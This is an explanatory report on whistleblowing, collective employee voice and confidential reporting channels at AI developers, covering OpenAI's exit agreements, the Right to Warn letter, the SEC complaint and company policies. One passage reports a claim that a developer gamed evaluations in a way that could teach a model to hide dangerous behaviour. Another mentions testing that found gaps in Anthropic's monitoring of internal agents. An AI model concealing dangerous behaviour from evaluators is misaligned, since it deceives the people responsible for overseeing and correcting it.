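# Collective employee voice and confidential channels for safety concerns at AI developers

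## Why AI company staff matter as a source of warnings, and why few speak first

AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, that train advanced general-purpose AI models. Their staff often learn of a safety problem before regulators, customers or journalists do. Some have reported what they knew through company hotlines, to government agencies or to the press. Others have acted together by signing open letters or joining unions. Outside groups now also offer services that hold a worker's report until a colleague files a matching one, and pledges that bind nobody until enough people have signed. Collective voice means two or more employees raising a concern or making a demand together, with or without a union.

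The first employee to speak up risks losing their job, a large equity stake in the company and their reputation, while the fiftieth usually risks much less. Employees who would gladly speak up together can therefore all stay silent. The newer tools are meant to address this problem.

### What staff can see

Outsiders know about a new model roughly what its developer chooses to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study requested by California's governor, describes "systemic opacity" in the industry, including in how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, testing before release, and effects after release. Staff deal with these things every day. The person who ran a test knows its result before anyone has decided whether to publish it. Engineers know which check the team dropped to meet a launch date, security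 staff know about incidents that never reached the press, and researchers have seen designs that the public will not hear about for months.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, collected sixteen cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders took concerns to journalists anonymously. In one, insiders said OpenAI had cut the safety evaluation of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI worked from public sources and did not check the cases with the companies, so these remain insiders' accounts.

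An older example shows why published test scores do not close the gap between what staff and outsiders know. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a study that the US State Department commissioned from the firm Gladstone AI. One of the study's sources, an expert with direct knowledge of an unnamed AI company, judged that the company was gaming its evaluations. A developer that knows the questions in advance can adjust a model to pass, but this may only teach the model to hide the dangerous behaviour, and someone who sees only the score could not tell.

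*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that whistleblowers in other industries bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. That figure applies only loosely to AI companies, because fraud is a crime with a known definition, while much of what worries AI staff is not a crime and has no such definition.

US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report a breach of the law. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues pointed out in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (June 2025) that no US law specifically governed the development of dangerous AI. An employee who thinks that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, or that a week of testing was far too little, may have no breach to report. OpenAI employees tried to get around this in July 2024 with a complaint under securities law, arguing that the company had misled investors by failing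 to keep its public safety promises. Wilson and colleagues noted that the same employees would have had no case at a company that had made no such promises.

California has since passed a law that protects certain staff who report "catastrophic risks", but it defines the term narrowly. In an example from Gantt, a Harvard law student writing on the labour-law blog OnLabor, an employee discloses that a model makes users emotionally attached to it and contributes to psychotic episodes. That disclosure would probably fall outside the definition.

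Insiders can also be wrong or unsure. *Launching Third Opinion*, which announced a service that puts anonymous questions from AI staff to outside experts, drew on conversations with more than 50 people in the field. Few colleagues may understand a given worry, there is little precedent for what is acceptable, and confidentiality agreements limit whom an employee can ask. An employee may have found a serious problem or misunderstood the situation, and cannot easily tell which.

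### Where a report goes, and who knows its author

An internal report goes to someone inside the company, such as a manager, a compliance officer or the board. An external report goes to a government body or to the public, usually through the press. The law treats these two external routes very differently. Ganz and Koch want US legislators to protect reports to regulators and members of Congress, but advise against seeking the same protection for public disclosure because it would be unprecedented in the United States.

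Most people who take a concern outside their company raised it internally first, as did all six of the named whistleblowers AIWI studied. This is little evidence of how well internal channels work in general, since a concern that a company quietly fixed would never have entered AIWI's collection.

Reports can also be either confidential or anonymous. The recipient of a confidential report knows who made it and undertakes not to reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who made it. Either kind can be internal or external. OpenAI, for instance, has run an internal line for anonymous reports from employees since April 2024. Its policy also recognises their right to go to government agencies, where they might give a name in confidence.

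A confidential report protects an employee only if the recipient keeps their identity secret. An anonymous report doesn't depend on the recipient in this way, but its content can still point to its author. If six people saw a test result, a leaked description of it leaves six suspects. In one of AIWI's cases, from February 2026, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to internal Slack messages, email and documents, and used it to work out which employees had had access to information that appeared in news articles.

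### Leaving or speaking up

An employee who thinks the company is on the wrong course can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Managers can learn from a departure that something is wrong, but they can learn what it is from a complaint, if they listen. Hirschman also observed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organisation loses the critics it most needed.

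Resignations are a real worry at AI developers because a safety researcher who leaves sees no further test results, and the remaining team is probably less concerned than before. Some people resign and speak out at the same time. Fortune (2026), reporting on an Anthropic researcher's resignation in September, noted that several researchers had publicly quit AI companies over the past few years with warnings of catastrophe. The Anthropic researcher wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly".

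Staying quiet can also be a deliberate choice. Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of the people who shared concerns with his team expected public whistleblowing to end their influence over key decisions. That is a reasonable motive for staying quiet, as long as they eventually use that influence.

### What retaliation looks like

Dismissal is the easiest form to establish because anyone can see that the person has left, but the two sides dispute the reason. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded several high-profile dismissals at Google amid conflicts over ethical or scientific objections, which the company often described as security or academic disputes. The best-known case is that of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. According to AIWI, her manager had approved her research before executives blocked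 its publication and she was pushed out; Google said at the time that it had accepted her resignation. Whether OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 belongs in this group also depends on the company's reasons.

The threat of losing equity is well documented. Until 2024, OpenAI tied departing employees' vested equity to a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids criticism of a company, even criticism based on public facts. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, risking equity that AIWI puts at about $2 million, or 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later dropped the terms.

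Former staff have also faced legal action. Meta secured an order that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from disparaging the company. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, put the penalty at $50,000 for each breach and accused Meta of trying to silence Wynn-Williams. Meta responded that Wynn-Williams signed her non-disparagement agreement voluntarily.

The evidence is much weaker for the remaining forms:

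- Visa loss is a risk without a named case. Ganz and Koch explain that a foreign employee who loses the job can lose the visa with it, and may then struggle to pursue a claim in a US court.
- Exclusion from projects is mostly something staff expect. One AI employee whom Wilson and colleagues quote anticipated "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A manager can nearly always find another reason to leave somebody off a team.
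- Informal blacklisting is an allegation. A former Google Cloud director claimed in a lawsuit of November 2025 that his supervisor had marginalised and "blacklisted" him after he reported the supervisor's misconduct, which had nothing to do with AI safety.

Whistleblowers who win in court may still end up out of work. According to AIWI, Tesla put Lukasz Krupski under surveillance and sanctioned him after he reported safety concerns there. He won both of his legal cases and about £10,000, but he remains out of work. Colleagues notice outcomes like this, although his unemployment does not prove that anyone blacklisted him.

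The Future of Life Institute found no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI or Anthropic between its summer 2025 index and November 2025. This is mildly reassuring about dismissals, which tend to become public, but it is almost no evidence about less visible forms of retaliation.

### The first-mover problem

Take an invented example. An engineer holds $2 million of unvested equity, which she will receive only if she stays in her job. She thinks that the company would dismiss her with a probability of 30% if she raised a concern alone, and 3% if she raised it with fifty colleagues. Her expected losses are:

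- alone: 0.30 × $2,000,000 = $600,000
- with fifty others: 0.03 × $2,000,000 = $60,000

Suppose she would accept an expected loss of $200,000 to get the concern heard. She would join the fifty but would not go first. If all fifty-one feel the same way, they would accept a combined expected loss of $10.2 million, and speaking together would cost them only $3.06 million in expectation. The first-mover problem is that nobody speaks even so, because whoever starts faces the $600,000.

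Game theorists would call this a coordination problem, because each employee's best choice is to speak if she expects the others to speak and to stay silent if she expects them to stay silent. Free-riding is a separate problem. Once fifty colleagues have made the case, an employee's own signature adds little and still costs her $60,000, so she may prefer to leave it to them. Getting people to act at the same time solves the coordination problem but may not stop the free-riding.

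Expected value treats a 30% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $600,000, but few people whose savings are mostly company equity would consider them equal. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median total pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, of which 44–57% is equity. The calculation also excludes the possible loss of salary or a visa, and legal fees. Resigning in order to speak costs even more, since it normally means forfeiting all $2 million of unvested equity rather than only risking it.

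The example depends entirely on the fall from 30% to 3%, and those numbers are made up. There is reason to expect some fall, because a company that dismisses fifty-one engineers loses a team and has to explain itself to the press and perhaps to a court. But it could dismiss only a few. Three per cent of fifty-one is one or two people, and if everyone knows that those will be the organisers, the organisers are no safer than before. Early retaliation means punishing the first few people before others have joined or before an authority has acted.

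Speaking up in numbers does not always protect employees. In 2021 Alibaba, which develops AI models, dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also dismissed ten colleagues who had publicised the matter inside the company.

This arithmetic applies only once the colleagues have found each other. Wilson and colleagues describe how ten more Boeing employees went public after the death of the whistleblower Joshua Dean. Each had seen hazards, but they did not know of one another, so they could not present the full story. Wilson and colleagues argue that a joint report would have made it harder for Boeing to dismiss the complaints one at a time. The same could easily happen at an AI developer, where one person might know that their team skipped a test and someone on another team might have seen the behaviour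 the test would have caught. Asking around would connect them, but it would also show everyone they asked that they had a concern.

### What surveys of staff have found

No published survey gives a reliable figure for how many AI company employees have concerns or fear reporting them. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic expressed worry about their employers' approach, but he gives no numbers. He may mean the Gladstone study, which fits the year and the companies. That study drew on conversations with more than 200 experts, only some of whom worked at AI developers, and published selected remarks without names or employers. The remarks are useful testimony, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of employees have concerns.

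Another anonymous survey, by OAISIS (now AIWI), did ask AI staff about reporting. In their 2025 summary of it, Wilson and colleagues reported that employees either did not know of channels for raising concerns or feared retaliation if they used them. They gave no sample size, question wording or percentages, but promised a fuller analysis in the following months. One respondent thought that going to journalists anonymously might work best for an urgent concern, but would have preferred a more structured channel. Another knew of no government channel and believed that using one would have broken a confidentiality agreement. Such a belief can keep a person quiet even where the agreement could not be enforced.

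AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges developers to publish their whistleblowing policies, also cites a respondent who felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. It reports that a "large share" of insiders interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, but it gives no counts either. Both publications argue for stronger protection and print selected quotations. The people most afraid of exposure may also have declined to answer, while those with a grievance had more reason to respond, so the results could be biased in either direction.

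Newer work has not yet filled the gap. The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026) reports interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chip manufacturing and research. The engineers readily identified ethical risks, but many lacked the authority or support to act on them. They are a wider group than the staff of AI developers, and they mostly discussed everyday risks such as inaccurate outputs and unfair automated decisions.

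AIWI's second survey, for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, was still open in June 2026. It covers barriers to speaking up and the channels people use, and Coventry University's ethics board approved its design. It includes questions that only insiders at these companies should be able to answer, to keep out impostors. AIWI promises respondents "no metadata collection" but states on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form.

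## The 2024 OpenAI exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI had to give up either their freedom to criticise the company or equity they had already earned. The terms became public that month after one researcher refused them. Within weeks, he and twelve others published a letter asking AI companies to let their staff warn the public about risks.

### What departing employees had to sign

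OpenAI employees get much of their pay as equity, which vests in portions over several years. At most technology companies, employees keep their vested equity when they leave. But departing OpenAI employees had 60 days to sign a general release giving up legal claims against the company, or they would lose their vested equity. The release included a non-disparagement clause with no end date. Vox journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by the blogger Willison, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would have breached it.

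Some people had far less than 60 days, and in at least two cases the papers expired after seven. When one employee asked for another week to review them, OpenAI replied that it required a signature within the seven days. A second employee asked for two more weeks, and OpenAI warned them that not signing could affect their equity.

After another former employee declined to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat. He would keep his units but could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets its staff sell shares to investors. OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so he might have owned equity worth millions and never been able to sell it. The founding documents of the company that held the equity also allowed OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its discretion and to choose who could sell.

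Nearly all departing employees seem to have signed the exit agreements. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a post reproduced by Fortune (2024) that he signed "for no other reason than to avoid losing my vested equity". The secrecy of the agreements made it harder to refuse. People who had signed could not warn colleagues to see a lawyer before resigning, and anyone considering refusing could not find out whether others had refused.

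### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald, he said that he had urged Sam Altman, the chief executive, to "pivot to safety" in 2023, and that Altman agreed but little changed. He resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit papers, which put his equity at risk. He valued it at about $1.7 million, the lower end of the press estimates in AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. If that was 85% of his family's net worth, they would have had about $300,000 left without it.

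On 11 May he confirmed his refusal in a comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He could discuss the exit agreement because he had not signed it, though he was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Vox published its investigation on 17 May.

Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then obtained company documents that, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*, carried the signatures of Altman and other senior executives. His signature makes his account harder to accept, though it does not prove that he had read the clause. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier.

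On 23 May OpenAI wrote to its former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not the person had signed. In an accompanying statement carried by NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described the release as covering a majority of past employees. AIWI counts only five who have publicly confirmed their release, and cites a LessWrong estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

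Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept his equity, but he had no assurance of that when he refused, and he was protected by press coverage rather than by any rule. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that OpenAI's promise did not change the law, so another developer could still offer its staff the same terms. A court might decline to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but the threat of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose. California's whistleblower law came later, and a federal bill introduced in May 2025 would create rights that contracts could not waive.

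Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and accused it of betraying its non-profit mission. Under the old exit agreements, any of them who had signed would have risked their equity by making this accusation.

### Who signed the letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024 with thirteen signatories. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind.

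| Employer and status | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, current | 0 | 4 |
| OpenAI, former | 5 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, current | 1 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind, former | 1 | 0 |

Five of the thirteen signatories were current staff at the companies the group was addressing, and of these only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave his name. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that the current OpenAI employees feared retaliation. They may have had in mind the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April, reportedly for leaking. In Aschenbrenner's account, which Zvi's *OpenAI #8* discusses at length, OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than just warned because of a memo about security.

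Little is public about how the group formed. According to AIWI, Kokotajlo organised it with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left OpenAI in 2021. AIWI also says that the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and represented the group without charge. The well-known AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

The split between named and anonymous signatories made sense. People who had already left could no longer lose their jobs, and OpenAI had just promised not to touch their equity, so they could sign publicly on behalf of colleagues who had more to lose. AIWI's follow-up of the named signatories describes no retaliation. Nanda still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, while Ziegler and William Saunders, another former OpenAI engineer, now work at Anthropic. But no current OpenAI employee signed by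 name, so these outcomes are limited evidence of what would happen to one who did.

### The four requests

The signatories argued that AI companies know far more about the risks of their systems than they have to tell governments or the public, and that ordinary whistleblower law covers illegal acts while many of these risks are legal. They asked companies to commit themselves to four principles:

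1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other vested benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" process through which current and former employees can raise risk-related concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
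3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public, as well as with the board, regulators or an independent organisation, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. If other processes have failed and a current or former employee then makes confidential information about risks public, the company will not punish them for it.

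The Right to Warn letter calls for voluntary promises, which a company could accept in a blog post without giving employees anything they could enforce. The signatories did not define "risk-related", and the risks they listed, from deeper inequality to human extinction, would cover almost any serious complaint about an AI product.

### What a verifiably anonymous process would need

The letter does not describe how a "verifiably anonymous" process would work, and the phrase is ambiguous. Read literally, it means that employees should be able to check that a report cannot be traced to them, rather than take the company's word for it. It would be hard for a hotline run on a company's own systems to meet this standard, because the company controls the network and the logs, and employees cannot inspect them.

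A regulator who gets an unsigned report about a skipped safety test needs some reason to believe that its author works at the company and could have known about the test. If five such reports arrive, the regulator would also like to know whether they came from five people or one.

Both kinds of check are reasonable, but they conflict, because most evidence that somebody works at a company also identifies them. A payslip, for example, has a name on it. Evidence of access identifies the author more gradually, as each detail that makes the report more credible also reduces the number of people who could have written it. In a hypothetical company of 1,000 people, proof of employment leaves 1,000 possible authors, proof that the author works on safety testing might leave 40, and proof that they attended a particular meeting might leave six.

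The usual compromise is an intermediary, such as a lawyer, who checks the employee's identity and passes on the report without the name. The report is anonymous to the regulator but only confidential with the lawyer, so the employee has to trust the lawyer. The letter's own anonymous signatures also required trust, because readers could not check that four of the signatories worked at OpenAI and had to rely on the organisers.

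Cryptography can remove some of the need for trust. In a blind signature scheme, each employee's own software creates a random number and disguises it, and the company signs the disguised number. The software then removes the disguise, leaving a valid company signature on a number the company has never seen. An employee can attach the signed number to a report as proof of employment, and the company cannot match it to a person. If every employee gets exactly one number, the recipient can also tell whether a report has five authors or one. The scheme works only if nearly every employee collects a number, because otherwise the company could narrow its suspects to the few who asked for one. The signature doesn't prove that the employee had access to the facts, and details in the report that only a few people could know may still identify its author.

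### Going public as a last resort

The most ambitious request was protection for public disclosure. Even advocates of stronger US whistleblower law, such as Ganz and Koch, advise against asking legislators for this protection. The signatories made the request more acceptable through staged escalation, in which an employee approaches recipients in a fixed order, moving to the next when the previous one fails to act or cannot be trusted.

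Under the Right to Warn letter's proposal, an employee with confidential information about a risk should first use the company's anonymous process, if it has an adequate one, and may go public only if that process fails. If the company has no adequate process, the employee may go public immediately. Either way, the employee should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. Criticism that reveals no protected information does not have to wait, since the letter's principle of open criticism already covers it.

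This gives companies a reason to build a good process, because a company without one has no claim to hear about a problem first. But the signatories did not say who decides whether a process is adequate or when it has failed, and they set no deadline. Suppose an employee reports on 1 June that a model due for release on the 20th failed a safety test. The board promises a review, but by the 19th she has heard nothing more. If she goes public because she thinks the process has failed, the company may say that the review is still under way and dismiss her for leaking. A deadline in the original commitment would have removed much of this uncertainty.

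### OpenAI's reply and the missing details

In response, OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held told the New York Times that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". She also pointed to its anonymous hotline for staff and, according to AIWI, to the safety committee it had set up in late May. Her statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four requests. Google did not respond to requests for comment.

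Ziegler replied on CNN that, given the commercial pressure to move quickly, outsiders could hardly tell how seriously OpenAI took its safety commitments, so employees needed to be able to speak out. That is a fair response to a company citing its own record, although it does not show that the record is bad.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the charges thin on evidence and complained that such letters rarely connect general alarm to particular products or decisions. It counted one specific allegation in the New York Times article. Kokotajlo, relaying what others had told him, said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft denied this and said the tests had used no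 OpenAI models.

The signatories wrote in the letter that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns to anyone except the companies, and Platformer accepted this as a possible reason for the lack of detail. It accounts for the missing test results and internal emails, but the signatories could have described safer development without revealing any secrets, and they said little about it. Their requests do not really depend on such details, because staff need a safe way to report concerns whether or not this particular group had found something alarming. Without the details, though, readers could not tell which signatories knew of a serious hazard and which had a general unease about the company.

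### The securities complaint

In July 2024 the dispute over OpenAI's contracts reached the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws that protect investors. The law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto had filed a formal complaint on behalf of "one or more" anonymous whistleblowers, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, so there may have been only one. The complaint is confidential, but the firm's 1 July letter to the SEC's chair reached Congress and then the Washington Post.

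The case rests on an SEC rule that Grassley (2025) quotes in a later letter to Meta. The rule forbids impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law, and "threatening to enforce" a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. Because a threat can be enough to break the rule, Altman's defence that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity would not settle the matter.

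Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

- OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
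- Employees had to give up the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

All four concern the contracts, not the broken safety promises that Wilson and colleagues describe in their account of the July complaint. The last involves large sums, as Bullock and Arnold report that the SEC has awarded whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2012.

The firm asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract that contained a non-disclosure agreement and to fine the company for each improper agreement. It also asked the SEC to make OpenAI tell past and current staff about the violations and their right to report, and correct its culture of secrecy. OpenAI had already changed its exit agreements by then, but that might not protect it from a penalty. In 2015 the SEC penalised the engineering company KBR over a similar agreement even though KBR had agreed to fix the wording.

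According to the Press Herald (2024), OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected reports to any government agency and that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May. Five senators had also written to the company, and Kwon promised them that it would not enforce such terms. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024), an Iowa Republican, asked Altman for the revised agreements, the number of times since 2023 that employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. AIWI found no public sign that the SEC had acted on the complaint.

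### Which requests companies have adopted

- On non-disparagement, OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped the terms from their standard exit agreements, while Meta and xAI had by January 2026 published no assurance that theirs allow safety reports.
- On verifiably anonymous reporting, OpenAI has its hotline and a published reporting policy, but AIWI found it unclear whether the process is separate from the company's lawyers and executives.
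- On open criticism, former OpenAI and Anthropic staff are mostly free to speak, but no developer appears to have promised its current employees the same freedom in the terms the signatories proposed.
- On public disclosure as a last resort, no developer appears to have made the commitment.

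## Reporting channels inside AI companies

The Right to Warn signatories wanted a reporting process that staff could trust, and OpenAI has published the most complete response so far. In January, OpenAI (2026) issued a 13-page Raising Concerns Policy to replace a three-page version from October 2024. OpenAI divides reports into misconduct and AI safety concerns, and handles the two very differently.

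### A report's path through OpenAI

OpenAI's policy is open to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. The Right to Warn letter had asked for a process that was also open to former staff, but OpenAI includes them only in an appendix for European Union countries, where the law requires it.

Under OpenAI's policy, an AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. OpenAI's examples include a breach of its Preparedness Framework (its own rules for managing severe risks from its models), gaps in the testing or launch process, and new capabilities that bring new risks. Employees do not have to show that anyone broke a law, so the policy covers many concerns that US whistleblower law does not. Misconduct is a breach of law, regulation or company policy, including an intentional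 breach of OpenAI's policies on AI safety. If a manager hid a failed safety test in defiance of company rules, that would be misconduct, but if the team reviewed the result and sincerely judged the model safe enough, an employee who disagreed would have a safety concern.

OpenAI employees can report misconduct to their manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, the company's hotline. OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns through ordinary discussion within their team, but they may escalate at any time to Compliance or to the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages. OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) listed managers, HR, Legal and the hotline. AIWI had criticised the Legal team's control of that process because company lawyers have a duty to protect the company.

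When OpenAI employees report a concern to Compliance under their own names, the report is confidential, and OpenAI promises to share it only with people who need to know. Employees can also report anonymously through the Integrity Line. OpenAI states that it has no access to metadata that would identify them, and it can send them questions through the line without learning who they are. This is close to the "verifiably anonymous" process in the Right to Warn letter, but employees cannot verify that they are anonymous.

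The next steps depend on the category. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to a team such as Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. Investigators collect documents, interview the people involved and try to determine whether anyone broke a rule, then agree on the outcome with the appropriate manager. The person who reported normally gets an update within 30 days. In some cases, including retaliation and harassment, OpenAI may contact them again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. It may also notify the audit committee of its board of directors.

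When someone raises a safety concern at OpenAI, Compliance and subject experts ask whether the right people are making the decision and have enough information to make it. If so, they can close the matter. Otherwise, they can take it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is "not considered a formal investigation". The company sets no deadline for the review and promises an anonymous reporter only that Compliance will follow up and tell them when it has ended.

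The reviewers never have to decide whether the model is safe to release. If the executive in charge of the launch knew about the failed test and approved the release anyway, the review could end there under the rules. If no executive knew, the procedure might work well, because it would show the result to somebody who could delay the launch. Timing is a problem in both categories, since even the 30-day update for misconduct could arrive as late as 1 July, eleven days after the release.

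OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports in good faith, and its definition covers subtle forms such as a pattern of isolating someone. Staff who retaliate risk dismissal. But the definition excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a poor performance review is one of the easier ways to punish somebody without admitting it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also found nothing in the policy that makes these promises legally binding beyond what statutes already require. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made a similar criticism of the 2024 version. Most US technology staff work "at will", so the company can usually dismiss them without giving a reason. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may show how much protection the policy gives in practice.

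OpenAI's policy allows staff to report to a government body at any time without telling the company first. It names the SEC, the US National Labor Relations Board and Congress, among others, and links to the California attorney general's hotline for reports of potentially catastrophic safety issues. But it lists media leaks as misconduct, and mentions protection for public disclosure only in its EU appendix. When it announced the policy, OpenAI said confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

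OpenAI also protects people who help a colleague raise a concern, but its policy contains no procedure for a joint report. Compliance tracks every concern, so it would know if five engineers had separately reported the same failed test. Anonymity makes it less risky to be the first to report, but the engineers would not know about each other's reports, and each may believe they are the only one who reported the failure.

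### What other developers have published

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's rules for developing and releasing models safely. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), staff can report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, and the reports go to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan. Reports about his own conduct go to the company's president instead. Anthropic has separate policies for other misconduct, which it had not published at that time.

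Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three channels for safety concerns: the RSP line, an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of the company's services, and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

A channel for reporting breaches of a company's own rules covers only what those rules require. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a danger threshold. Once a company has withdrawn such a pledge, employees can no longer report a failure to pause as a breach, though OpenAI's broader category of safety concerns would still cover the risk itself.

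Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. Outsiders know about these policies mostly from codes of conduct and from companies' answers to surveys. In an earlier survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), xAI said its policy was private because it applied only to xAI employees, but the same is true of most staff policies, including those that other companies publish.

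The table combines AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy with the company-by-company findings of the Future of Life Institute (2025) and the 2026 index. "Survey" means that a company described the point in a survey answer but has published no policy text on it.

| | Anthropic (RSP breaches only) | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full whistleblowing policy | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
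| Who may report | Employees and board members, apparently also research partners | Employees and extended workforce | Employees; wider coverage unpublished | Employees |
| What counts | Suspected breaches of the RSP | Concerns under Google's code of conduct | Concerns under Meta's code and harassment policy; full scope unpublished | Survey |
| Who receives and investigates | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the officer is involved | Channels in the code; investigation process in survey | Channels in the code, including an Integrity Line | A designated role (survey) |
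| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way contact | Unpublished; confidentiality in survey | Two-way anonymity unpublished; confidentiality promised | Unpublished; confidentiality in survey |
| What the reporter hears back | No deadline found | Time frames in survey | No deadline found | No deadline found |
| Retaliation | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden (survey) |
| Reports to government | Protected | Protected (survey) | Some information on outside channels | Public statement covers imminent threats to public safety |

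Prospective employees can't read xAI's policy, though current employees presumably can. It is also unavailable to lawyers who want to compare its terms with those of other developers before advising a client.

### Staged escalation

The Right to Warn signatories proposed escalating concerns in stages, from a company's own process to the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a different sequence for outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. The developer would make a senior safety officer formally accountable for reviewing the evaluators' findings. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to an independent oversight body, which could be the board or a group such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the officer and the oversight body failed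 to deal with a particularly serious concern, it would go to a government body.

Evaluators are in a much safer position than a company's own staff. Under the proposal, they would agree on their access and legal protections in advance and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. In March 2026, an employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors the AI agents it uses internally and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. METR wanted its employee to report such problems, whereas an Anthropic engineer with the same findings would be reporting them to the company that decides her pay. Staff therefore need more freedom than evaluators to skip a stage.

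Some companies may not have an executive risk officer to receive concerns first. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on whether they included a dedicated officer of this kind. The median score was 0%, and only Anthropic, which scored 75%, described a similar position in detail.

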